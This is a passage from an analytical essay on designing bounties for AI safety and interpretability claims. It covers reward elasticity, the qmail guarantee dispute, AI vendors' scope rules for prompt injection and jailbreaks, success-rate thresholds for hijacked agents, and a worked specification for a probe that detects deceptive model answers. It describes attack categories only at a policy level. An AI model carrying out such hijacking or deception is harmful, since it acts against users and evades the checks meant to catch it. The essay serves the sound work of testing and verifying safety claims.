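Veterans, those who had submitted a report before the increase, also changed what they worked on. They reported more top-tier and high-merit bugs, while the share of all bugs found in ordinary Google applications fell by about half. This suggests some veterans could have found more valuable bugs earlier but had not thought the search worth their time.

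Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing bug hunters into professionals, who look for bugs as a significant source of income, and incidental hunters, who come across a bug while using a product. An incidental hunter needs enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, and a larger reward than that changes little. A professional compares rewards across companies and chooses where to spend the next month. The explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not know what the newcomers had done before. The newcomers may have been professionals who had worked on other companies' bounties, or people with ordinary skills who worked harder because the pay was better.

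The effect may not last. Later in 2025, top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones. The total kept rising and more newcomers arrived, but by then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools had made bug hunting easier, so nobody can say how much of this was due to Google's increase.

Public rewards now also attract AI-generated reports. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of them (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google's finding that higher pay did not increase the number of entrants dates from when writing a plausible report still took a person some effort.

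### What other studies found

Sridhar and Ng (*Hacking for good*, 2021) had estimated a much lower elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2. They used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 50,000 valid reports, and adjusted for the age of each programme and the company's size, industry, fame and speed of response. Their results imply that a typical programme, which received four valid reports a month, would get about half a report more each month if it doubled its bounties. They concluded that hackers were largely motivated by things other than money, and that companies with small budgets could still benefit from offering bounties.

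This estimate is close to Google's figure of 0.21 for all bugs. The two studies differ because Sridhar and Ng had no reliable data on severity. If a higher bounty leads someone to spend a month on one critical bug instead of five trivial ones, the number of reports falls even though the company is better off. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they probably underestimated the elasticity for this reason. Google's results also fit what HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng, which was that beginners cared least about pay and the best hackers, who had more choice, cared most.

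In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson used public data from the winter of 2018–19 to estimate that the average HackerOne programme paid about $84,000 a year in bounties and received 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. That is about $540 per report. The total was more than the cost of hiring one software engineer, which they put at $65,133 using London salaries, but less than the cost of hiring two. The comparison leaves out platform fees and the staff time spent sorting reports, and nobody knows how many of the 156 flaws an extra engineer would have found or prevented.

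Across programmes, the average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports. (The paper gives the correlation as 0.02295, but 5% implies about 0.23, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) This weak relationship is poor evidence of what happens when one company raises its rewards. A company that pays well may have run its bounty for years and have few easy bugs left, which would hide the effect of higher rewards.

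Bug hunters give a different impression of their motives when asked directly. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the items listed, and interviewed 24. Money ranked first among the benefits, followed by learning and enjoyment. Reputation ranked second to last, ahead only of rewards such as T-shirts.

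The researchers gave each factor a worth, π, so that the chance of a hunter preferring factor j to factor k is πⱼ/(πⱼ + πₖ). Money had a worth of 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would therefore prefer money to reputation 80% of the time, but to learning only 53%. When hunters chose between programmes, scope had a higher worth (0.156) than the expected reward (0.120), because a wide scope gives them more places to look.

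Hunters can value money highly without responding much to a higher bounty. Someone who already finds every bug within their ability, or who has only ten free hours a week, will welcome the extra pay but submit the same number of reports. Asking hunters what they value therefore doesn't measure elasticity, which is how much their behavior changes when the reward does. The survey's researchers also recruited mainly people with published bug reports, so they missed those who had tried bounties and given up.

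The funding of the two elasticity studies is some reason for caution. In one, Google employees assessed Google's own decision. HackerOne paid for the other, by Sridhar and Ng. It employed Ng, had previously employed Sridhar, and sells bounty services to the smaller companies that the study encourages, though it let the two researchers publish any result that didn't identify a customer or hacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre funded Walshe and Simpson's Oxford study, which has the least obvious conflict of interest but the weakest design for judging the effect of a raise. The US National Science Foundation funded the survey, with an additional gift from Google. Higher pay probably brings in few additional ordinary findings but a useful number of valuable ones. The evidence for the additional valuable findings comes mainly from one company over six months.

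### Ways to pay

Most software bounties pay only for a valid finding, so hunters earn nothing for a search that fails. Nine of the 24 people whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed described uncertain payment as a source of stress, and five said it kept them from hunting full-time. One estimated that they could earn more than 150,000 a year but couldn't live with the irregular payments. Seven thought that pay should reflect effort as well as results.

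ERROR pays a fee plus a bonus, which removes much of the risk of working for little or no pay. Sridhar and Ng report that Google paid established hackers a retainer for taking part regularly, plus bonuses for results. Jack Cable, one of HackerOne's top researchers, told them he found this attractive. Sridhar and Ng worried that such offers would draw the best people away from poorer companies. HackerOne's chief executive, Mårten Mickos, disagreed, arguing that hackers need two or three years to build a reputation and that smaller companies can hire them in the meantime.

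Grants, such as Corellium's $5,000 grants for checking Apple's claims, pay for the work whatever it finds. They also influence what people work on. Wang and colleagues note that a large grant to a few of Google's top researchers in December 2024 drew them away from the ordinary programme. However, their study excluded bugs found through grants, so it can't show whether grants find more per dollar than prizes.

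A grant also requires the sponsor to choose people in advance. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company's cybersecurity grant programme had reviewed over a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects. An open prize can reach capable people whose grant applications would have been rejected.

In November 2026 OpenAI combined several kinds of payment in its security bounty. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Exceptional critical findings can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. These include:

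- a multiplier for high-quality reports, for example those with a reliable demonstration of the flaw;
- a loyalty scheme with five tiers, in which people at higher tiers earn larger bonuses;
- separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features.

The multiplier would suit a bounty on claims particularly well because it rewards reporters for supplying evidence of a systematic failure. Lack of that evidence was the most common reason for rejecting reports at DEF CON. Loyalty bonuses might help keep the veterans who found many of the additional valuable bugs at Google. They have a drawback when the sponsor is defending its own claim, because a reporter close to the next bonus tier has more to lose from a public dispute with the company.

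OpenAI also promised to make up the difference for rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. Without such a promise, people who expect an increase have a reason to hold back what they've found.

The new rewards are for security flaws. OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety flaws in March 2026 with a maximum reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws, Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. If professionals compare rewards, as Wang and colleagues suggest, those who can do both kinds of work will mostly choose security.

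Trail of Bits, a security company that sells reviews, argues for hiring reviewers instead of relying on bounties. It has a financial interest in this view, but the data on who finds bugs support part of its case. Walshe and Simpson found that HackerOne's top 100 users had submitted 40,690 of the site's roughly 72,000 vulnerability reports, when the company had over 200,000 registered hackers. If so few people submit most of the reports, a sponsor could hire some of them, tell them where to look, and give them access that it wouldn't give the public. At $16,800 for each extra high-merit bug, a reviewer who costs $250,000 a year would justify that cost by finding 15 that the company would otherwise have missed.

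Hiring works less well when the sponsor can't tell in advance who will succeed. Google's productive newcomers came forward in response to higher rewards. A hired reviewer also depends on the sponsor for the next contract, which matters more when the job is to refute the sponsor's claim than when it is to find a bug the sponsor wants to fix. Companies can hire reviewers and offer bounties at the same time. When OpenAI announced the changes to its bounty in November 2026, it also said that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would test its defences alongside its own staff.

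### Paying for checks on interpretability claims

Checking an interpretability claim is more like searching for high-merit bugs than ordinary ones, since it takes expertise and a careful report. An elasticity above 1 would therefore be encouraging if it carried over to interpretability. But Google could draw on veterans who were working on other targets and on skilled people who may have come from other companies' bounties. Interpretability has no comparable group of freelancers, and many of the people who could check a claim already have full-time research jobs. A higher reward may persuade some of them to spend a few weekends checking claims, but it can't quickly increase the number of qualified people. In the short run, a sponsor could pay much more and mainly reward the same few people for work they would have done anyway.

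Compute can also cost more than the earlier examples suggest. Comparing a trained network with a random one cost tens of dollars for a single layer of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A thorough check of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and activations 8,192 numbers wide would need a separate sparse autoencoder for every layer of both the trained and random versions. With the same amount of text and autoencoders scaled up in proportion, this would take about 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is roughly 1,200 GPU-hours, or $3,000.

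The reporter spends money on testing a claim whether or not it turns out to be wrong. In software, a bug hunter who finds nothing in one part of a website can move on after an hour. But someone who tests whether a circuit explains a model's behaviour has to complete most of the experiment before learning that the claim holds.

Suppose checking a claim takes 90 hours at $100 an hour plus $3,000 of compute, for a total of $12,000, and one claim in ten has a flaw that qualifies for a reward. A careful reviewer would need a prize of $120,000 to break even on average, which is more than Google's maximum. If two equally fast reviewers check the same claim and only the first to report is paid, the break-even prize doubles. Charging reporters a deposit to discourage bad reports would raise it further.

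An upfront fee solves this problem but can also reward careless reviewing. A reviewer who receives $10,000 in advance and a $20,000 bonus for finding a flaw also breaks even on average. But someone who skims the paper and reports no flaws keeps the $10,000 for almost no work, and their null result looks much the same as a careful reviewer's.

A sponsor could pay for careful work that finds no real flaws by planting a known error in each reviewer's materials and paying reviewers who find it. They would still get a bonus for finding a real flaw. Suppose careful reviewers find the planted error 80% of the time and skimmers 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume careful reviewers always find a real flaw if there is one and skimmers never do. The table compares four ways of paying reviewers.

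| Payment | Careful reviewer's average pay | Skimmer's average pay | Chance that a careful reviewer earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 prize | $12,000 | $0 | 90% |
| $10,000 fee, $20,000 bonus | $12,000 | $10,000 | 0% |
| $12,000 grant | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0% |
| $15,000 for the planted flaw, $20,000 for a real one | $14,000 | $1,500 | 18% |

A careful check costs the sponsor about the same under each scheme, but a prize moves the risk to the reporter, who may be a student unable to afford nine failures in a row. Payment for planted flaws costs slightly more in this example, but it gives careful reviewers a good chance of being paid and skimmers little reason to apply. It works only if reviewers can't find the planted error by comparing their copy with a published one, so it suits claims that the sponsor hasn't yet released. The planted error must also take careful review to find,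 or the sponsor could end up paying reviewers for running a 50-cent text check.

Sponsors can offer more than money. Hunters in the survey valued learning almost as much as pay, and an interpretability researcher may value the chance to study the internals of a model that the company doesn't release. In the example above, free computing time would save the reporter $3,000 and lower the break-even prize from $120,000 to $90,000. The sponsor would need to provide access to the model's activations anyway, so running the reporter's experiments on its own machines might take little extra work.

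Nobody has measured how much reward size affects who looks for flaws in these claims or what they find. A sponsor with many claims to test could do so by offering $10,000 for flaws in 20 randomly chosen claims and $30,000 for flaws in another 20. This would separate the effect of the reward from other changes better than a comparison of results before and after Google changed its rewards on a single date. With only 20 claims in each group, the difference would have to be large to be convincing. Two flawed claims in one group and ten in the other would be hard to attribute to chance, but four and seven would not. Some of the difference would also come from reviewers leaving the lower-reward claims for the higher-reward ones, so the sponsor should compare the total number of flaws found in both groups with the total from an earlier round in which every reward was the same.

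## Deciding which flaws are payable

A reporter earns a reward only for a flaw within the scope. The sponsor usually writes the scope, and a narrow one saves it money and protects its claim. The sponsor also often interprets the scope after reading the report, when it knows which interpretation would cost it money. One dispute over such an interpretation, involving a mail program called qmail, lasted 15 years.

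### The qmail guarantee

Daniel J. Bernstein wrote qmail because he was sick of the security holes in sendmail, the standard program for moving email between servers. In March 1997 he promised $500 to the first person to publish a "verifiable security hole" in the current version. *The qmail security guarantee* gives one example of such a hole, a user taking over another account. It excludes denial-of-service attacks, which stop a service from working, and problems outside qmail, such as operating-system bugs.

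A group of qmail's users ran a separate one-year contest with tighter rules, and nobody won. In *ANNOUNCE: qmail Security Challenge*, Sill (1997) listed four kinds of bug that would qualify and promised that a committee would test each claim on a minimal installation based on qmail's instructions.

In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in qmail that appeared on 64-bit computers. One came from storing the length of a text as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero at 4,294,967,296. When a text outgrew its block of memory, qmail requested a new block about an eighth larger than it needed. In the test published in *64 bit qmail fun* (Guninski, 2005), qmail needed 4,030,573,940 bytes, and the extra allowance raised the request to 4,534,395,712. The number wrapped round, so qmail reserved only 239,428,416 bytes and began copying about four billion bytes into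 that space. Guninski noted that the attacks needed more than 4 gigabytes of memory for a single process.

Bernstein denied the claim. "Nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process," he wrote, referring to the component that receives mail from the network. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007) he repeated that nobody had found any security holes in qmail, and he raised the offer to $1,000.

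The security company Qualys rediscovered the flaws in 2020 and exploited the overflow on a default installation of Debian Linux. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) confirms that Bernstein was right about qmail-smtpd, whose memory Debian limited to about 7 megabytes. But qmail-local, the component that delivers mail to users' mailboxes, had the same flaw, and none of the qmail packages Qualys examined limited its memory. An attacker who sent one enormous message could run commands as almost any user except the administrator.

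Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service under a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended the same to others. He still didn't pay. In *Re: Remote Code Execution in qmail*, Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts, and that any bounty would belong to Guninski.

A developer who writes as Solar Designer then searched the files of qmail 1.03, the last version, for the word "limit". He reported in *Re: Short notes on qmail security guarantee* that he found no instruction to set a memory limit. The only mention he could find was in Bernstein's denial of the 2005 report, and that denial covered only qmail-smtpd. The qmail home page advertised mailing lists with "No random limits".

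Bernstein's first refusal was defensible because he was right about how people ran the component. His second is much harder to defend because he relied on a condition that was missing from the installation instructions and that no packager Qualys checked had applied to qmail-local. Under the users' 1997 rules, the committee would have followed those instructions, and the 2020 attack would probably have won on a machine with enough memory.

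Bernstein did pay for a flaw in another of his programs, djbdns, which handles internet domain names. In *djbdns 1.05 AXFRed Subdomain Overwrite*, Bernstein (2009) awarded Matthew Dempsky $1,000 for a bug that "affects very few users", because it broke the expected security "in a reasonable situation". He had rejected the qmail report because he considered its situation unrealistic. Neither guarantee defined a reasonable situation, though the djbdns offer listed examples of flaws that would and wouldn't qualify. In *The djbdns security guarantee*, Bernstein also declared his judgment final but promised to report any disputes on the same page, so readers could see what he had refused.

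### What sponsors put in their rules

Larger programmes have longer rules, but many sponsors keep the same freedom to interpret them. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 programmes on HackerOne in January 2016 for *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. Square, a payments company, hid a "flag" in its system and offered $1,000 to whoever found it, which left little to interpret. Envoy, by contrast, asked for "issues that are very clearly security problems". Twitter kept discretion over whether to pay and how much, and Yahoo reserved the right to change its terms at any time.

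Bug bounty programmes with more than 750 words of rules fixed an average of 189 bugs a year, compared with 49 for those with fewer than 250. Longer rules may not be the reason, since large websites have more bugs and more to write rules about. When Laszka and colleagues adjusted for the average bounty, the programme's age and the site's traffic, the association with length halved. It almost disappeared when they also adjusted for what the rules covered.

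Two clauses were still associated with more fixed bugs, a policy on duplicates with about 47 more and a policy on publishing findings with about 60 more. Hunters may prefer sponsors who commit to rules on points that often cause disputes, or well-run companies may both write better rules and fix more bugs. The analysis covered only 54 programmes and counted bugs rather than disputes, so it can't show whether clear rules prevent disputes.

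AI companies often give reporters less guidance. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no reporting channel and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
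| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept flaws that break a familiar security rule and are more likely to reject flaws in what the model says. Their most common reasons for rejecting a report were that it showed no measurable impact (eight vendors), described expected behaviour (seven) or couldn't be reproduced consistently (five). None of the 17 named flaw types covers false or unsupported claims about a model. Someone who showed that a lie detector performs worse than advertised would have to persuade the vendor that this was some other kind of flaw.

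Another 115 vendors accepted reports in general but had written nothing about AI flaws. They may still accept reports of such flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed some although its policy doesn't mention them. But a reporter has to investigate the flaw before finding out whether the vendor will accept the report.

Sponsors can also set a wide scope but give participants too little access to test most of it. Kucenko and colleagues compare bias bounties using a list of design choices from the Algorithmic Justice League, which treats scope and access separately. Twitter gave participants its model and code, whereas participants in a US Department of Defense contest could only query a language model. Participants with only that access could not test a claim about the model's internals, even if it were in scope.

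Twitter also published its scoring scheme, but not the winners' scores. The League objected that outsiders therefore couldn't see how the judges had applied the scheme, and that some of its terms needed definitions.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI opened its safety bounty on 25 March 2026. It pays for:

- agents that take harmful actions, including agents that an outsider hijacks by planting instructions in something they read (prompt injection);
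- leaks of proprietary information, including information about the models' reasoning;
- ways around account controls, such as bans and limits on automation.

OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* treats this threshold as a rule for the whole programme, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacking and the resulting data theft.

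The general rules are vaguer. Issues must be "consistently reproducible", and OpenAI pays for bug fixes, not general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. The essay quotes another passage, in which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result isn't "a one-off fluke". A researcher whose attack works one time in five can't tell from these rules whether it qualifies. SecurityWeek notes that OpenAI keeps discretion over rewards.

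In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn found two rewards averaging $500 in the programme's first days. The essay later counted six rewards, and the average over the latest three months was $250, the minimum payment. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why, so outsiders can't see how it interprets its rules.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme but pays for them in its private biology bounties, where it has defined the target precisely. For GPT-5, it required the winning prompt to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation, but kept discretion over awards for partial success. These bounties show that a company can write a workable definition of a payable jailbreak.

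Google's exclusions have changed over time. Google (2023) excluded reports of using a product to do harm that was already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was available online. The limit is reasonable, but someone has to judge what was already possible, and for whom. An expert may be able to assemble an answer from scattered papers when a beginner could not. Google's managers later admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

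The AI programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though the company still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But the Effective Altruism Forum essay lists harmful actions caused by prompt injection among the flaws Google rewards. So Google may pay a researcher for a planted instruction that makes its AI act against a user, but not for one that only changes what the model writes.

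Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks. One is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is persuasive for rude language but not for instructions on spreading a disease, which could harm people outside the session. The other is that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* makes a similar point about product features in general: the risk of abuse often comes with the feature, so the company adds protections instead of removing the feature. That is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak as if it were a fixable bug, but Google could still pay for flaws found in a claim, because it could correct the claim, as the Allen Institute corrected OLMo's model card.

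### Rare failures and flukes

The essay objects that a 50% threshold is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. OpenAI's threshold doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which the programme excludes, but the same objection applies to hijacked agents because an attacker can plant the same text where a hundred agents will read it.

If an attack works with probability q on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The same formula gives the number of tries a sponsor needs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. The last column assumes each run costs five cents.

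| Success rate per try | Attacker's chance in 100 tries | Runs the sponsor needs | Cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 | $0.25 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 | $1.45 |
| 2% | 87% | 149 | $7.45 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 | $150 |

The 50% rule excludes an attack that works 2% of the time, even though such an attack is dangerous if the attacker can repeat it and easy to confirm if the sponsor can automate the test.

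The sponsor needs some protection against flukes. Someone who tries a thousand prompts once each and submits the one that worked may have found only the model's ordinary failure rate. Rerunning that prompt many times would show whether it works more often than the others. Repairs to rare flaws are also harder to verify, because the sponsor needs 149 clean runs instead of five. With agents, each run may require fresh accounts and a staged website. At $5 a run, each check would cost $745, and staff would still have to read the results.

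On balance, a 50% success rate is hard to justify as a cut-off for severe harm. A sponsor could ask the reporter how many tries they made and how many succeeded, repeat the test, and set a lower threshold for more serious outcomes. That would rule out flukes but still cover an attack that steals data from one user in fifty.

The wording of a claim should set the threshold for paying a bounty on it. One well-documented leak, however hard to repeat, would refute a claim that an agent never sends passwords to strangers, but it would not refute a claim that the agent does so in fewer than 1% of attacks.

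### A worked specification

Suppose a company claims that its probe catches at least 95% of a model's deceptive answers, with at most 1% false alarms. It offers $30,000 for refuting the claim and $8,000 for showing that the probe also responds to something other than deception. This example, including the specification below, is invented.

| Item | What the company fixes in advance | Who could escape without it |
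|---|---|---|
| System | One dated model version, the probe, the layer it reads and its alarm threshold | The company could say that the reporter tested the wrong version, or move the threshold to suit each complaint |
| Data | English answers of 20–300 words on five listed topics, from a published generating program; the reporter chooses a topic | The company could call the reporter's examples unrealistic, or the reporter could hand-pick failures |
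| Deception | A false answer, given after a prompt that rewards lying, to a question the model answers correctly at least nine times in ten when asked plainly | The company could call missed lies honest mistakes, or the reporter could call honest mistakes lies |
| Materials | Access to the model's activations, the probe, the generating program and the labelling instructions | The company could make a claim that nobody outside can test |
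| Sample | Two fresh draws by the adjudicator, each with 400 deceptive and 2,000 honest answers | The reporter could win with a small, lucky sample |
| Refuting result | At least 32 missed lies in both draws, or at least 32 false alarms in both | The company could dismiss any shortfall as noise |
| Lower tier | The probe flags at least 20 of 200 honest answers that have a property the reporter names, and at most 4 of 200 that lack it | The company could ignore a serious weakness because its headline figures still held |
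| Rule changes | The old rules apply to work submitted within 60 days of a change | The company could narrow the scope while reporters were still working |

An honest answer here is a correct answer to a plain question. The adjudicator discards false answers that don't meet the definition of deception, so neither side can use them.

The threshold of 32 allows for bad luck. A probe that catches exactly 95% of lies will miss 20 out of 400 on average, and 32 or more about 0.7% of the time. One with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% will raise 20 false alarms in 2,000 honest answers on average, and 32 or more about 0.8% of the time. Luck matters much more in small samples. A probe that catches exactly 95% of lies will miss at least two out of 20 about 26% of the time, and a reporter could present that as a catch rate of 90% or lower.

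The second draw protects the company against repeated attempts. If 50 people submitted reports against a probe that caught exactly 95% of lies, and the adjudicator made one draw for each, the chance that at least one report succeeded by luck would be 28%. Requiring the probe to fail two draws lowers that chance to about 0.2%. The reporter's own results can't count as one of the two draws, because someone with the generating program could run it privately until a bad sample appeared.

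These rules favour the company when the claim is only slightly wrong. A probe that really catches 90% of lies will fail both draws about 86% of the time, but one that catches 93% will fail both only about 6% of the time. With ten times as many deceptive answers, and the threshold adjusted to match, the 93% probe would fail almost every time. The company should publish these chances along with the rules, so that reporters know how large an error must be to be worth looking for.

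The lower tier covers weaknesses that an average can hide. Suppose 2% of honest answers quote someone else's lie, as in "The captain said the ship was safe, but he knew it wasn't". If the probe flags 30% of these and 0.2% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.8%.

The claim that the probe's false-alarm rate is at most 1% is true, yet someone who used it on summaries of fraud trials might get false alarms on nearly a third of them. Whoever reported this problem would earn $8,000. The finding would show that the probe responds to quoted lies, but not that it misses real ones.

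Even a careful specification may cover less than people expect. This one excludes misleading omissions and any lie the model tells just as readily when asked plainly. A customer worried about a model that lies consistently would get no assurance from the 95% figure. But the customer could see this from the definition, which wasn't possible with the original one-sentence claim.

### Why vague claims are safer

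A company that publishes such a specification gives outsiders a way to embarrass it. A competitor that says its probe "provides a useful signal of deception" takes no comparable risk, because almost no result would contradict that statement. Bounties could therefore penalise the companies that make their claims easiest to check.

This happened with qmail. Bernstein counted fourteen security holes in sendmail that became public in 1996 and 1997. He had promised that qmail had no security holes, and he was still defending that promise in 2020.

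The same could happen in AI safety if people judged companies by how many bounties they had lost. One company might make ten precise claims and lose two bounties, while another made ten vague claims and lost none. The second would look more reliable, although nobody had tested its claims. Rege warned that a bounty could lead researchers to withhold their code. It could also lead a company to avoid scrutiny by dropping the number from its claim.

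Sponsors could pay a small reward for showing that no test could refute an important claim. For example, a reporter might show that a company's wording would let it call a probe useful even if the probe missed half of all lies. The company could answer by publishing a specification. To avoid getting too many complaints about marketing language, sponsors would have to limit this reward to a list of claims that people rely on, such as the premises of a safety case.

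An outside funder could go further by choosing claims according to how much depends on them, then asking each company to specify what would refute its claim. If a company refused, the funder could list the claim as untested. This is probably the better remedy, because a company that benefits from vagueness has little reason to pay people to complain about it. It would work best if the funder were a large customer or a regulator, which could refuse to rely on a claim until the company provided the specification.

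## Judging whether a reported flaw is real

The adjudicator of a reported flaw must determine whether the result reproduces, whether it contradicts the claim as written, and how much it matters. A report can pass one of these tests and fail another. Guninski's attack on qmail worked on a machine with enough memory, but people argued for 15 years about whether it broke Bernstein's guarantee.

Running code can usually settle whether a result reproduces, if the sponsor has kept the exact version of the model that the reporter tested. It can also settle whether the result contradicts the claim, but only if the sponsor has stated the claim precisely enough. How much a flaw matters is always a judgement. The table applies these three tests to flaws from earlier examples.

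| Reported flaw | Does it reproduce? | Does it contradict the claim? | How much does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe misses too many lies | Run it on fresh answers | Compare the misses with the published threshold | Depends on who relies on the probe, and for what |
| A second circuit passes the same tests | Run the tests | Only if the claim was that there is no other circuit | Depends on whether anyone planned to act on the first circuit |
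| A detector was tested on only 20 lies | Count the test cases | Not if the claim gave only a catch rate, which may be correct | Depends on how much the decision rests on that rate |

Safety research in general divides in a similar way. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks among the problems whose results anyone can measure. It is much harder to quantify whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

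An adjudicator who can't reproduce a result may have set up the experiment incorrectly, so the reporter should have a chance to correct the setup before the adjudicator rejects the report. Publishing a separate answer on each of the three points also helps, because a reporter who learns only that a report was "invalid" can't tell whether to send better code or argue about the wording of the claim.

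### Who should decide

| Adjudicator | Conflict of interest | Expertise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | Saves the reward and protects its claim by rejecting | Knows the system best | Staff time |
| A bounty platform | The sponsor is its customer | Strong on software security, probably weak on interpretability | A fee to the platform |
| An independent panel | Lower, but members may be the authors' friends or rivals | High, if the right people agree to serve | Several experts per report |
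| A single neutral arbiter | Low, if both sides accept the choice | Limited to what one person knows | One expert per report |

In software, the sponsor's wish to fix the bug partly offsets its conflict of interest. A company that has published a false claim may not want to correct it, particularly if customers are relying on it.

Platforms act as the contact point when a reporter and a programme disagree, according to Laszka and colleagues' study of programme rules. Casey Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, says that a platform also has a commercial interest in how every statistic looks (Ellis 2026, *Needle problem?*, which is mainly about the strain on those queues).

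Rege's proposed panel of three senior researchers would be more independent, but expensive if it read every report. If each member spends five hours on a report at $150 an hour, the panel costs $2,250 per report, or $225,000 for a hundred. If an engineer first spends an hour rerunning each result, at $100, and only 20 reports pass this check, the total falls to $55,000. The sponsor can do the reruns itself as long as it publishes the code and output, so that reporters can show where a rerun went wrong. Outsiders should decide what the claim means and how serious the flaw is, and the sponsor should appoint them before any reports arrive. In the Red Team Challenge, for instance, the authors and critics had a neutral arbiter from the start.

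### How often experts agree

An independent expert may still be unreliable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how much safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better, in order to test AI models as judges. Such questions have no independent answer key, Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, so agreement among people has to serve as one.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues found that the first-round preferences of researchers who were not paired to discuss the proposals agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

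The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which people were more likely to agree. For each pair, one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and every other model's result was within the range expected from guessing.

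The 77% figure is too optimistic for disputed bounty reports, because Baig and colleagues removed the close calls and appeals would be mostly close calls. The human figure also depends on quick reading. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *TasteVal* (2026), which also compares AI systems with human experts, paid each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting a task. An adjudicator with a whole day for one report might do better than the researchers in *TASTE*.

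Discussion between two adjudicators helped less than the rise in agreement reported by Baig and colleagues, from 53% to 68%, suggests. The 53% covers all judgements before discussion, but the 68% covers only those made with strong confidence afterwards. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 59% to 68% among strongly confident judgements and fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. An adjudicator's confidence therefore seems worth recording, but discussion may only bring the two adjudicators closer to each other.

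Choosing a proposal is also a different task from checking a flaw. TASTE is most relevant to judging how much a flaw matters, and much less relevant to checking whether an experiment reproduces.

### What an appeal can correct

Agreement between two experts is not the same as accuracy. If there is a right answer, and two equally good judges make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. With accuracy a, the chance of agreement is

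a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 68% then means that each judge is right 80% of the time, and agreement of 77% means an accuracy of about 87%. The first-round agreement of 53% means an accuracy of only 62%.

Suppose adjudicators are right 80% of the time about both valid and invalid reports, and 20 of 100 reports are valid. The table compares four ways of deciding, assuming the loser appeals whenever the rules allow it.

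| Rule | Valid reports paid, out of 20 | Invalid reports paid, out of 80 | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjudicator, no appeal | 16 | 16 | 100 |
| A rejected reporter can appeal to a second adjudicator | 19.2 | 28.8 | 168 |
| Either side can appeal, and a third adjudicator settles disagreements | 17.9 | 8.3 | 232 |
| Five adjudicators vote on every report | 18.8 | 4.6 | 500 |

If only reporters can appeal, three valid reports that were wrongly rejected get accepted, but the program also pays for 13 more invalid ones. Letting either side appeal works much better and takes a little over two readings per report. However, the calculation assumes that experts make mistakes independently. Experts who trained in the same few groups will often make the same mistakes, so extra votes will help less than the table suggests.

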